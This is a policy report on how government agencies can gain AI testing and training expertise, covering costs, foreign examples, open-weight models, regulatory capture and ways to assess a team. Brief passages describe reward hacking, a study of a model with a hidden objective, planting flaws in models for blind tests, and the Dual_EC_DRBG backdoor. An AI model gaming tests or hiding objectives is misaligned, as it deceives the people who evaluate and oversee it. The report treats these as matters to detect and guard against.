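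The estimate for research assumes models with 7 billion weights, trained on 2 trillion tokens of text. Each run costs about $175,000, and the team needs many runs because research largely means changing one thing and trying again. For the top level, Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. At $3 an hour, a run of that size costs about $1 billion, and newer models may need more. Companies also pay for many experiments and failed attempts before the final run, so a government starting from nothing should expect to spend several billion dollars.

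The first four rungs together cost about $13 million a year, not counting secure rooms and isolated networks. A single frontier training run would cost about 80 times as much.

### What a team learns on each rung

Testing shows what a model does. Engineers who build software around the model also learn how much of its success depends on its tools, since the same model may fail with one search program and succeed with another.

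Fine-tuning lets a team see how training causes a model's behavior. For example, a model rewarded for code that passes certain tests may learn to recognize the tests and produce the expected answers without solving the problem. Someone who has watched this happen will look for it in a supplier's model. A team that can fine-tune can also plant a fault in a model and see whether its testers or contractors find it.

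Training a model from scratch gives researchers control over all of its training data. They could train two small models whose data differs only in whether it includes chemistry papers, then measure how much a dangerous ability depends on those papers. Training a frontier model would also give them experience with keeping tens of thousands of chips working together and with abilities that appear only in large models. Few of an agency's jobs require that experience often enough to justify the cost.

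### Do testers need to have trained a model?

Some people think that only those who have trained models can judge them. Their main argument is that training models gives people tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to put into words. For example, a trainer who sees a model praise a user's bad plan may suspect that training rewarded it for answers people liked. She would check whether the model also softens bad news in reports to commanders. A tester without her experience might record the praise as an isolated fault.

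In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 Vanderbilt paper, Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argue that the government should own data centers, organize public data and employ people who build AI systems. They expect these employees to also judge private services more accurately, which would reduce high costs and poor work in contracts. This agrees with the evidence from highways, but it doesn't show how large a model an agency's employees need to have built.

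Assessing a foreign developer gives the argument its best support. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 2.7 million chip-hours. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for any one token, so the training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Each chip must have sustained

3.3 × 10²⁴ / (2.7 million × 3,600) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second,

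which is about a third of its rated speed for ordinary training. Anyone can do this sum, but it takes experience, or a conversation with someone who has it, to know that a third is realistic and the claim therefore believable. A trainer would also have known how much the widely quoted cost of $5.6 million left out. It covered only the final run and excluded earlier experiments, as DeepSeek itself said.

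Less than a month later, on the day of President Trump's inauguration, DeepSeek released a world-class model. Senator Mark Warner said it caught American intelligence agencies "off guard", according to Hindustan Times. Analysts who understood the December paper might have been less surprised. But Warner also complained that the agencies had penetrated few Chinese technology companies, and staff who can train models cannot make up for missing intelligence. Demand for analysis of foreign AI is growing, since the White House has told the Director of National Intelligence to give priority to the subject, from chips to applications.

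One argument against the claim is that CAISI and UK AISI found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent and Claude without having trained either. This shows that testers don't need to have trained the model they are testing. But some of the institutes' testers may have learned their skills at AI companies, so it doesn't show that people who have never trained any model would do as well.

An experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, suggests that access to a model's weights and training data matters a great deal. They trained a model with a hidden aim, which was to get high scores from the programs that grade answers, even where those programs are mistaken. Three teams of researchers with access to the weights and training data discovered the aim, while a fourth team that could only send prompts did not. Four teams are too few to be conclusive,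 but an agency choosing between hiring a famous model trainer and getting better access to a supplier's model should seriously consider the access.

People may also draw the wrong lessons from a small training run. The Grok 4 run was about 6,000 times as large as the research run in the table. Researchers can often predict from small models how fast the average error will fall with scale, but they are much worse at predicting when a particular ability will appear. Someone who has trained only small models may be too confident that a large one cannot do something.

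The claim seems to hold for fine-tuning but not for frontier training. A testing team should include a few people who have fine-tuned models. A group that assesses foreign developers also has good reason to train small models. One such group could serve the whole intelligence community, and most agencies would gain little from a second one.

### What happened when agencies built their own

Israel provides the best public evidence on tacit knowledge. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the Israeli army formed a team to find intelligence uses for models like it. Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, asked to put OpenAI's model on an offline network, but OpenAI refused. Existing models also handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects in the calls the unit intercepts. The team made little progress until the Gaza war began in October 2023, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing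 ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*.

Reservists from technology companies, including Israel's AI21 Labs, then joined the unit. A security source told +972 that the reservists brought knowledge "accessible only to a very exclusive group of companies worldwide". The unit trained its model on about 100 billion words of Arabic, many of them from surveillance of Palestinians.

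A rough calculation suggests that Unit 8200 lacked skill more than computing power. If an Arabic word averages two tokens, 100 billion words are 200 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per weight, so that would be enough for a model with 10 billion weights. Training it would take 1.2 × 10²² operations, or about 8,300 chip-hours, and cost roughly $25,000 at today's prices. Ten failed attempts would cost less than one engineer's yearly pay and overhead. But the real model's size isn't public, and the unit may have had few suitable chips in 2023.

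The war also brought urgency, and probably money, so the reservists may not deserve all the credit. The Jerusalem Post gives a similar account but draws heavily on the same investigation. The officer who led the project discussed it at a conference in Tel Aviv, so its existence is fairly certain, but it is unclear how well the model works. It was still in training in the second half of 2024, and +972 Magazine could not establish whether the army had put it to use. Meanwhile, the army used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, so it still relied on commercial suppliers.

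An agency that builds its own model also has no supplier who might object to how it uses the model. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch criticized Unit 8200 for training on the private conversations of people not suspected of a crime. Models sometimes repeat parts of their training data, so a soldier with access to the model might learn things he had no authority to look up. An agency that trains on intercepts needs rules about whose conversations it may use and who may query the model.

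France has taken a middle course. AMIAD, its military AI agency, has a partnership with Mistral, a French company and Europe's strongest developer, as Hindustan Times reported in 2025. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the forces access to Mistral's models and services. Mistral has also trained a model called Saba on material from the Middle East and South Asia, which makes it particularly good at Arabic. France thus gets models that the United States cannot easily cut off with an export order, though they generally trail the best American ones. Little is public about how much AMIAD's own employees contribute.

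The US Air Force instead tried building a service for users. In June 2024 it opened NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot for the Pentagon's unclassified network. Its research laboratory had built the chatbot from publicly available models. The Air Force retired NIPRGPT around the end of 2025, as the Pentagon moved its staff to GenAI.mil, a platform for commercial models. The first was Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon has since added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*.

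Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's digital and AI work, said in September 2026 that up to 2 million people a week were using GenAI.mil. He estimated in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* that perhaps 80,000 people in the department had used AI before the platform opened. Stanley has an interest in the platform's success, and high usage doesn't prove that employees benefit. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that most employees are better off with a company's product than with an agency's imitation of it. NIPRGPT may have taught its builders a lot, but an agency can get that benefit from a much smaller project.

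Even agencies that buy a company's model can fall behind by adding their own software. Many want to build "wrappers" around commercial chatbots, which often leaves them far behind the latest public models, according to Hindustan Times. When the supplier releases a new version, the agency has to connect it, test it and get it approved before anyone can use it. If this takes nine months and the supplier releases a version every three months, users will always be about three versions behind. Keeping the wrapper small and automating the tests shortens the delay, but a model on a classified network will always need some added software to control who may see which files.

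### What open-weight models offer

Open-weight models are the cheapest way for an agency to do more than test models. Its team can run them on an isolated network, remove their safeguards, fine-tune them on secret files and save every record without asking a supplier. The White House expressly allows agencies to adapt open-source AI. It also told officials to start joint exchanges of data and models by October 3, so that one agency could use a model that another had fine-tuned.

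Full access also lets researchers study what happens inside a model while it works. In 2026 Anthropic announced a method for translating a model's internal numbers into ordinary text, which may show when the model is about to deceive someone. The method needs vast amounts of computing power (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*), but an agency could still try simpler versions on a small open-weight model.

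Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average, and UK AISI puts the gap on hacking tasks at four to seven months. Since a leading model has typically kept its place for seven weeks, a team with only open-weight models would be about two to four leading models behind. This lag hardly matters for practice in testing and training, but it matters much more to a team defending a network against someone who has the newest model.

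Some of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and examining a model's weights can't rule out a hidden trigger. An agency can safely use such a model for experiments on an isolated machine, but it should be much more careful about letting one write software or summarize intelligence. An agency that relies on open-weight models also depends on developers continuing to publish them, since its own copy will fall further behind if nobody releases a better one.

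None of this lets an agency examine a model that a company has not released, because the company holds the weights. Tests on an open-weight model cannot show what the unreleased one will do, since the two differ in training, safeguards and abilities. The agency still needs the company to agree to give access, as with the 30 days of early access under Executive Order 14409, or a law that compels it to. Frazier and Rozenshtein propose that the president use the Defense Production Act to survey companies every quarter about their most capable models, including those they use only internally. This would reduce the risk of surprise, but officials would get the companies' answers rather than access to the models.

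Practice on open-weight models helps a team use early access well. A team that has already debugged its tasks and tools can spend most of the 30 days on the new model. The team's findings may also give defenders several months' warning, because attackers will probably be able to download models with similar abilities within a year.

### Government computers and the test range

An agency that trains its own models needs somewhere to do it. NSPM-11's roadmap for secure computing and a test range was due on September 3, 2026. By early December, neither the roadmap nor a site for the range was public, though officials may have finished a classified version.

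The idea predated the memorandum by almost a year. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for a Pentagon proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, beginning with a study of the technical, geographic, security and other resources it would need (DefenseScoop, 2025). Under the plan, the Pentagon would also arrange priority access to companies' computers in a national emergency. Such agreements could help sooner than a new building, but they would leave the Pentagon dependent on the same industry.

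In their article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and Horowitz see a dedicated range as one part of a system that also includes independent evaluation, talent and computing power. A range would be of little use without testers, but a staffed one could save a lot of duplicated work, since each agency would otherwise have to build its own simulated networks.

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is further along, though it is mainly a science program. President Trump launched it in November 2025 and gave the department 270 days to show a working platform for at least one scientific problem, according to the American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025). The department has since unveiled the platform. GovCIO Media reports that the department also has a shared service, the American Science Cloud, that connects models,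 data and supercomputers across the national laboratories. By October 2026 the program had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to Genesis, and companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help. But both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow at most about $468 million for Genesis work, and the department's temporary funding was due to run out on December 11, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The program's director, Darío Gil, says funding limits what the program can do.

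The Department of Energy's official list of *Genesis Mission* challenges includes nuclear deterrence and a project on understanding software for national security. In NSPM-11, the president also told the department to use Genesis for national security missions. However, AMD, the chip maker behind Lux, has named only projects on fusion plants, materials and river forecasts for the machine.

Lux opened to scientists in November at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with more than 4,000 chips. Half of its time goes to Genesis and the rest is for sale, according to TechRadar. Its theoretical peak is 20 × 10¹⁸ low-precision operations a second. If training used 30 percent of that, a run as large as Grok 4's would take

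5 × 10²⁶ / (0.3 × 20 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 83 million seconds,

or more than two and a half years with the whole machine. The small research run would take about four hours. Computers like Lux could therefore support a serious research group but not a government rival to the AI companies. A machine open to outside scientists is also the wrong place for intercepted messages, so intelligence agencies would need a separate one.

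That separate machine can be small. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, has built its own set of AI chips, called the Ultra Dense Environment, to test the models it uses for jobs such as assigning tasks to satellites and combining data, according to Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says*. An agency with a few dozen chips and people who know how to use them could start testing and fine-tuning models without waiting for the national range.

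## Keeping the team independent

A team with good testers and its own chips can still reach conclusions that suit the companies it examines. Scholars call this capture, the drift of a public body toward the interests or outlook of the industry it depends on or oversees. Capture seldom requires bribery, because a tester may hope to work for the company one day, admire its engineers, or know only what they have told her.

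### How an industry wins over its overseers

The classic account is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which treats regulation as something an industry obtains from politicians in exchange for votes and money. The industry has a lot at stake and can organize to supply both, while each customer loses too little to bother opposing it. As evidence, Stigler examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where farms used many trucks and where railroads had less to fear from competition by truck.

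Later economists applied this reasoning to individual officials, who may go easy on a firm that could hire them. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, especially in years when those firms were recruiting. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, had generally been tougher enforcers if they went on to defend accused companies, perhaps because toughness showed their skill. An AI tester could face both incentives. Finding a spectacular flaw would help her reputation, but repeatedly delaying a company's releases might hurt her chances of a job there.

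James Kwak, a law professor, described a subtler influence, which he called cultural capture, in a 2013 essay on the financial crisis. He suggested that officials more readily accept an argument from people they see as similar to themselves, as higher in status or as friends. This matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, because it then gives officials less to go on. Suppose a model deletes a file without being asked, and the company's staff blame a badly worded instruction. They may be right, but a tester who spent three years at the company may accept their explanation quickly because it comes from her old colleagues.

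Companies can also influence officials by controlling what those officials know. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because it changes fast, a few firms hold most of the resources, and those firms know more than their regulators. Officials who recognize their ignorance then turn to the companies for help. In-house testers reduce this dependence because they can produce their own evidence. But von Knebel, in a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, points out that people may need to work close to frontier developers to anticipate new risks. If an agency recruits such people, it will depend less on what the companies say, but more of its staff will have friends, investments and job prospects at those companies.

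### What AI policy experts worry about

The most useful evidence specific to AI comes from interviews. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024, showing them a list of ways industry might influence policy and asking which mattered most. The paper counts influence as capture only if it produced a policy against the public interest.

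| Kind of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence on academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Intellectual or social status | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

In fewer than seven interviews, experts singled out the revolving door, the movement of people between government and industry, and they disagreed about it. Two thought it was not yet a major problem. Another expected it to grow, possibly to the scale seen in the defense industry, once a single line of a rule could decide whether a company survives. An executive at an advocacy group compared AI to nuclear power in the 1950s, because few credible experts were independent of the industry.

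A former congressional staffer told the researchers that companies like to argue about technical details, where they know far more than officials. The staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Testers make that argument less one-sided. But the staffer also thought that offices with technical staff were less likely to choose the most extreme regulations. That may only mean fewer unworkable rules, but it suggests that experts can change what officials want as well as what they know.

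Kwak thought financial regulators had identified with banks. None of the experts suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the same way, but this could change if agencies start hiring many of their testers from AI companies.

The interview sample was small and not random, and the researchers approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They asked about regulation, before the United States had any such rules to enforce, so the answers may apply less well to military buyers and testers. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. The counts therefore show what well-informed outsiders feared in 2024, but are very weak evidence of how often it happens.

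### A director who was gone within days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead CAISI. He had worked at OpenAI and, since December 2024, at Anthropic. Earlier he had helped create MMLU and MATH, two of the most widely used tests of language models, so he would have needed little technical training for the job.

He left within days. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic, which it was then fighting in court.

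*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a different account from the Commerce Department's side, in which the department picked Chris Fall for the post while Burns was still onboarding. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Reports also conflict on whether Burns had properly started. Mitchell's outlet withdrew a statement that he would leave CAISI, while the Associated Press wrote, in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, that the government hired and then fired him.

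Both accounts could be partly true, since the department may have chosen Fall because the White House objected to Burns. Fall had not worked at an AI company, but he was otherwise well qualified, having run the Energy Department's Office of Science and spent more than three years as a vice president at MITRE. But a Commerce official later claimed that his appointment had always been temporary, which makes it harder to believe that the department dropped Burns for a better long-term director.

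If the Post is right, the White House treated past work for one company as disqualifying. Under an ordinary conflict rule, officials would have checked whether Burns still held shares or had a job to return to, and might have kept him away from tests of Anthropic's models for a time. That would have been a loss, because CAISI badly needs to understand those models, but a deputy could have overseen the tests. A general rule against company ties would do much more harm, since it would exclude most of the people who have worked on frontier models.

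Such a removal can also make the remaining staff less independent. Testers who believe their director lost his job over his former employer may hesitate to report good results for that company's model. An agency therefore has to protect its testers from its own political leaders as well as from the companies.

### Part-time officers and engineers on leave

Some arrangements let people serve the government without leaving their companies. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve: Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. Their unit, Detachment 201, was to advise the Army on matters such as adopting commercial technology and recruiting specialists. They would serve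 about 120 hours a year.

Palantir was already a large Army supplier, and within days of the ceremony the Pentagon announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. There is no evidence that any of the four influenced that contract, which officials had presumably been preparing for some time. The Army said the officers would not work on projects that could benefit their companies.

This promise is easier to keep for contracts than for general advice. An officer who urges the Army to buy more commercial AI may well benefit his own company, even though he isn't favoring any one supplier. The main federal conflict-of-interest law bars officials from taking part in "particular matters" that affect their finances, but it usually doesn't cover advice on broad policy.

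The four executives would also work only 120 hours a year each, which together is about a quarter of one full-time tester's hours. They may make introductions to the industry and explain how people in it think, but an agency should not count them as part of its ability to check the industry's claims.

Recruits to the Tech Force face stricter rules because they are full-time federal employees. The law treats the financial interests of a promised future employer as the recruit's own. An engineer on leave from OpenAI would therefore have to stay out of decisions about OpenAI's contracts for her whole two-year term unless her agency granted a waiver. OpenAI also could not pay her for her federal work. She could usually work on a company's contract while owning up to $15,000 of its publicly traded shares, but this exemption doesn't cover shares in private companies.

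Ethics officers need to understand the AI industry to apply these rules competently. An academic told Wei and colleagues that conflict reviews are less rigorous in AI than in older fields because ethics offices don't know the industry or the variety of jobs in it. For example, a recruit may sell her shares in Anthropic but keep a large holding in Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and an ethics officer unfamiliar with the industry could easily miss the connection.

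### What each remedy can do

Agencies have several ways to limit conflicts of interest, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Remedy | What it reduces | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recusal | Favoring a former employer | The team loses whoever knows the company best | Little direct evidence |
| Selling shares | A financial stake in the result | Some recruits will refuse | Clear reasoning, few measurements |
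| Cooling-off period | Hope of a job with the company | Fewer people will apply | Mixed |
| Mixed team | Shared outlook, and the cost of recusals | Recruiting is slower | Mostly indirect |
| Published methods and repeat tests | Leniency and honest mistakes | Time, and some loss of secrecy | Good evidence from pollution audits |

Selling shares removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Someone who owns $5 million of a company's shares gains $5,000 if a reassuring report raises their price by 0.1 percent. The government can let full-time employees defer tax on such a sale if they put the money into Treasury bonds or diversified funds. It cannot offer this deferral to anyone hired as a special government employee, which is the part-time status LawAI and IAPS proposed for their reserve.

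Owners of AI shares also have an interest in rival companies' results. A tester with shares in OpenAI may gain from a harsh report on Anthropic, so recusing her from tests of OpenAI's models is not enough. For anyone who will test several companies' models, selling the shares is much simpler than recusal.

Recusal suits people whose only remaining tie is a past job. Federal ethics rules generally keep a new employee out of matters involving an employer she left within the past year, unless her agency authorizes her to take part. If a model typically leads for seven weeks, about seven leading models will have been replaced before she can help, and her knowledge of the company will be less current. A reasonable compromise would be to authorize her to explain how the company trains its models, while other people run the tests and write the conclusions.

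American cooling-off rules mostly restrict what former officials may do for a new employer, such as lobbying their old agency. But for contracts above $10 million, one law bars certain officials, including the head of a technical evaluation team, from taking pay from the contractor for a year. Extending this ban to every tester would weaken the temptation that Tabakovic and Wollmann found among patent examiners, but it would make recruiting harder. For a senior tester who already gives up $500,000 over a two-year tour, another year in a job at government pay would raise the loss to $750,000.

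Hiring from a mix of employers leaves more testers available when some must recuse themselves. If nine of a team's 12 testers came from the same AI company, only three could test its models without a conflict of interest. If those nine came equally from three companies, nine of the 12 could test any one company's models. Testers from universities and national laboratories may also question habits that those from industry take for granted. However, many of the experts in the 2024 interviews thought targeted remedies for cultural capture were largely hopeless, and there is little evidence on whether mixing backgrounds works.

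An agency can check its own team for favoritism by removing company names from test records before anyone rates them. Suppose former employees of a company call 30 percent of 200 faults in its models serious, and their colleagues call 40 percent of another 200 serious, after a random split. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 200) ≈ 4.7 percentage points.

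The gap is about twice that, so it is probably not luck. If it shrinks when the models' names are hidden, loyalty is a likely cause. If it remains, the former employees may recognize the models by their style, or may know more about which faults matter.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, draws lessons from campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries. Its paper *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* reports their calls to separate public from private interests and set binding rules for contact between government and industry. An agency that tests frontier models cannot avoid contact with the companies that make them, because it needs their help to get access and deal with faults. But it can record meetings, send at least two people to each, and bar the companies' forward-deployed engineers from judging their own employer's models.

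Declaring a conflict of interest is, alone, a weaker remedy than it sounds. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), advisers helped people guess the value of coins in a jar. Advisers with a reason to exaggerate did so more when they had to disclose that reason, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate.

The best evidence for repeat testing comes from Gujarat, India. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund and had other auditors repeat some of the measurements (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, 2013). The assigned auditors became 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories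 then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much the repeat measurements contributed. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a test of an AI agent. Still, the AI companies that signed the September accord will hire their own auditors, much as the factories did, so an agency that relies on those audits should at least repeat a random sample of the tests.

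An agency can keep its tasks secret and still publish its methods for outsiders to check. While CAISI's publications are halted, agencies could show their methods to British testers or cleared academics, though a few chosen reviewers will probably find fewer mistakes than the public would.

### When the experts have aims of their own

An agency with excellent testers may also use their knowledge for its own ends. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies are only one of many groups that could sway a central AI regulator. Others include professions whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers and teachers. A security agency could be swayed by its own interests. It might exaggerate a model's dangers to win a larger budget, or play down a flaw that it hopes to exploit. Few outsiders could object, since the evidence would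 be secret.

Something like this probably happened with Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that NIST withdrew after the 2013 leaks. Computers use random-number generators to make encryption keys that nobody can guess. Dual_EC_DRBG was one of four generators in a standard NIST published in 2006, and it came from the NSA. NIST relied on the NSA's cryptographers and was required by law to consult the agency.

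The generator uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a special rule for adding them together. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times. This is easy, but with large numbers, working backward from the result to the multiplier is practically impossible. The generator holds a secret number *s*. It outputs most of the digits of the horizontal coordinate of *sQ*, then takes the horizontal coordinate of *sP* as its next secret number.

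Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. He sees the output and tries about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits, which gives him *sQ*. He then calculates

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*,

and the horizontal coordinate of *sP* is the generator's next secret number. From then on he can predict everything the generator produces, including keys. Anyone who doesn't know *d* sees numbers that look nearly random.

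Emails made public years later show that John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked in 2004 where *Q* had come from. Don Johnson, who was working on the standard, replied that it was in essence a public key for some random private key. He added that the NSA had rejected another way of generating *Q* and had not let him discuss the subject publicly. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft publicly showed how someone who knew *d* could predict the generator's output. NIST still kept it in the standard for about seven more years.

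Nobody has proved that the NSA knew *d*, but many cryptographers believe it did. In 2015 Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, called it regrettable that the agency had kept supporting the generator after the 2007 discovery. Later that year Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, disclosed that someone had tampered with its software. Juniper had used the same generator with a different *Q*, and researchers found that the intruders had replaced this *Q* with one of their own. This probably let them read Juniper customers' private traffic through the same weakness that may have given the NSA secret access.

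A panel of outside experts reviewed the affair in 2014 and advised NIST to strengthen its own cryptographic staff. NIST could still ask the NSA for advice, but it had to be able to judge that advice and reject it when necessary.

The case gives good reason to keep a second group of capable testers outside the NSA, whatever part the NSA plays in testing. It also shows that expertise alone is not enough, because Kelsey asked the right question and NIST published the generator anyway. The second group also needs the authority to withhold approval until it gets a satisfactory answer.

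NIST had done much better with the Advanced Encryption Standard, which it chose in 2000. It considered 15 designs from around the world and let anyone try to break them for about two years. It then picked one by two Belgian cryptographers. The NSA gave its opinion but did not supply the design.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. The NSA supplied the generator's design, whereas AI companies build the models the agency would test, so to abuse its position it would have to hide or distort a finding rather than plant a flaw. Outsiders would find this harder to detect. Shumow and Ferguson could work from a published formula, but nobody can derive a model's hacking ability mathematically, and outsiders may never see the model or the test. A misleading test result may do less lasting damage than a bad standard, though, because new models soon replace the one tested.

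The government already has a process in which officials from several departments decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw an agency has found or keep it for spying. But the NSA runs the secretariat, and the other departments can only discuss flaws they know about. AI testing could make it easier to check whether agencies submit all the flaws they find, if the testers keep complete records. For example, if the records show that a model found 300 new flaws and the NSA submitted 40, an inspector with the right clearance and enough technical skill can ask what happened to the other 260.

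## Judging whether an agency has the expertise it needs

A large number of AI specialists on staff is weak evidence that anyone at an agency can test a model. An inspector assessing whether the agency understands frontier AI will probably still ask for this number first, and the agency can easily report it every year.

### Why headcounts mislead

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) concluded that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts required AI skills, so it could not provide a reliable count. Officials had defined five AI work roles and given each a three-digit code. But the department had not assigned anyone to enter the codes in its personnel systems or decide what qualifications each role required, and it had set no deadline for either task.

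Without a definition, officials had to rely on how people described themselves. In a Pentagon survey of civilians who said they did AI work, about a quarter of the 93 who replied were operations researchers, who use mathematics to improve planning and logistics. Others were meteorologists or IT specialists. Some of these people might make good testers, but officials can't tell from a job title who has run an evaluation.

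A headcount can also understate an agency's expertise. *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce*, a paper from Georgetown University's research center CSET, argues that the Pentagon has AI talent it does not track.

In August 2024 the Pentagon told GAO that it would enter the codes by September 2026 and finish the work by March 2027, but that it needed more money. GAO had heard nothing further by September 2025. In October 2026, in another report titled *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations. By then the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI but still had not fully identified the people who worked on them.

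About 110,000 civilians left the Pentagon within a year, and the net loss after new hiring was just over 10 percent, according to Defense One (2026). The department could not reliably tell how much of its AI expertise left with them.

### Six tests of what a team can do

An inspector learns more by giving a team some work and checking the result. The pass marks below are rough judgments. An agency that uses AI only to draft routine letters can skip most of these tests, but it still needs to show that it can reject a bad product and manage without a supplier.

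| Test | What a pass looks like |
|---|---|
| Repeat a company's published result without its help | The scores agree, or the staff find out why they differ |
| Assess a new model quickly | A short written assessment within five working days, which later testing mostly confirms |
| Find planted flaws in a blind trial | The staff find and describe most of the flaws and raise few false alarms |
| Forecast developments in AI | Dated forecasts that beat a simple rule over at least 30 questions |
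| Influence decisions | Records of a purchase or deployment that changed because of a finding |
| Work without one supplier | Essential tasks running on a substitute within two days, with a measured error rate |

When staff try to repeat a company's result, their first score will often be lower. Suppose the company reports that its model solved 92 percent of a set of tasks and the agency gets 40 percent. The company may have allowed five tries at each task and counted any success. A model with a 40 percent chance on each independent try would succeed at least once in five tries with probability

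1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92 percent.

A team that works this out has passed. A team that simply reports 40 percent, or accuses the company of lying, has not.

The next open-weight model is a good subject for the speed test, because the agency can download it without anyone's permission. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 within 11 days, so five working days is demanding but realistic for a shorter assessment. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security practitioners, who named speed of response as the most significant gap in defending against AI threats. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, supported the survey.

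For the blind trial, a separate group, perhaps at a national laboratory, can fine-tune ten copies of an open-weight model. It plants a flaw in five of them, such as leaving one type of ship out of summaries. It trains the other five on harmless material, so that the testers can't spot the flawed copies just by checking which ones have changed. The trial needs clean copies because a team could otherwise get a perfect score by calling every model flawed.

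If the testers know that five of ten copies are flawed, there are 252 possible sets of five, so they have about a 0.4 percent chance of picking the right set by luck. They have about a 10 percent chance of getting at least four right. With 20 copies, ten of them flawed, the chance of getting at least eight right by luck is about 1 percent, so a score of 80 percent is much more convincing in the larger trial. The chip time for fine-tuning might cost less than $2,000.

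The flaws should resemble real ones. Philip Reiner and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first AI center, write in their foreword to the survey that early military AI failed where the data was dirtiest. A flaw that appears only in garbled radio transcripts is therefore a better test than one that appears in clean text.

The inspector can score forecasts with a standard formula. If an analyst gives an event the probability *p*, her score is

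(*p* − *o*)²,

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose she gives ten events an 80 percent chance each and eight of them happen. Her average score is 0.16. Someone who said 50 percent every time would get 0.25, and someone who said 99 percent every time would get about 0.20. The agency should also compare her with a simple rule, such as assuming that Chinese models will stay as far behind American ones as they were last year. Analysts who can't beat this rule add little to it.

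Evaluations do little good if buyers ignore the findings. To check, an inspector can pick a few finished evaluations and ask for records of what the buyers planned before each one and what they did afterwards. She should not require a fixed number of rejected products, because that would give testers a reason to exaggerate faults. The Pentagon may have trouble producing records of how evaluations affected its purchases. It was one of four agencies that told GAO they were not prepared to collect lessons from their AI purchases, such as useful contract terms on testing, because their policies did not require it.

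GAO also surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools for finding targets and processing surveillance. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain the uncertainty. But an agency that doesn't monitor a system probably won't notice when it should withdraw it.

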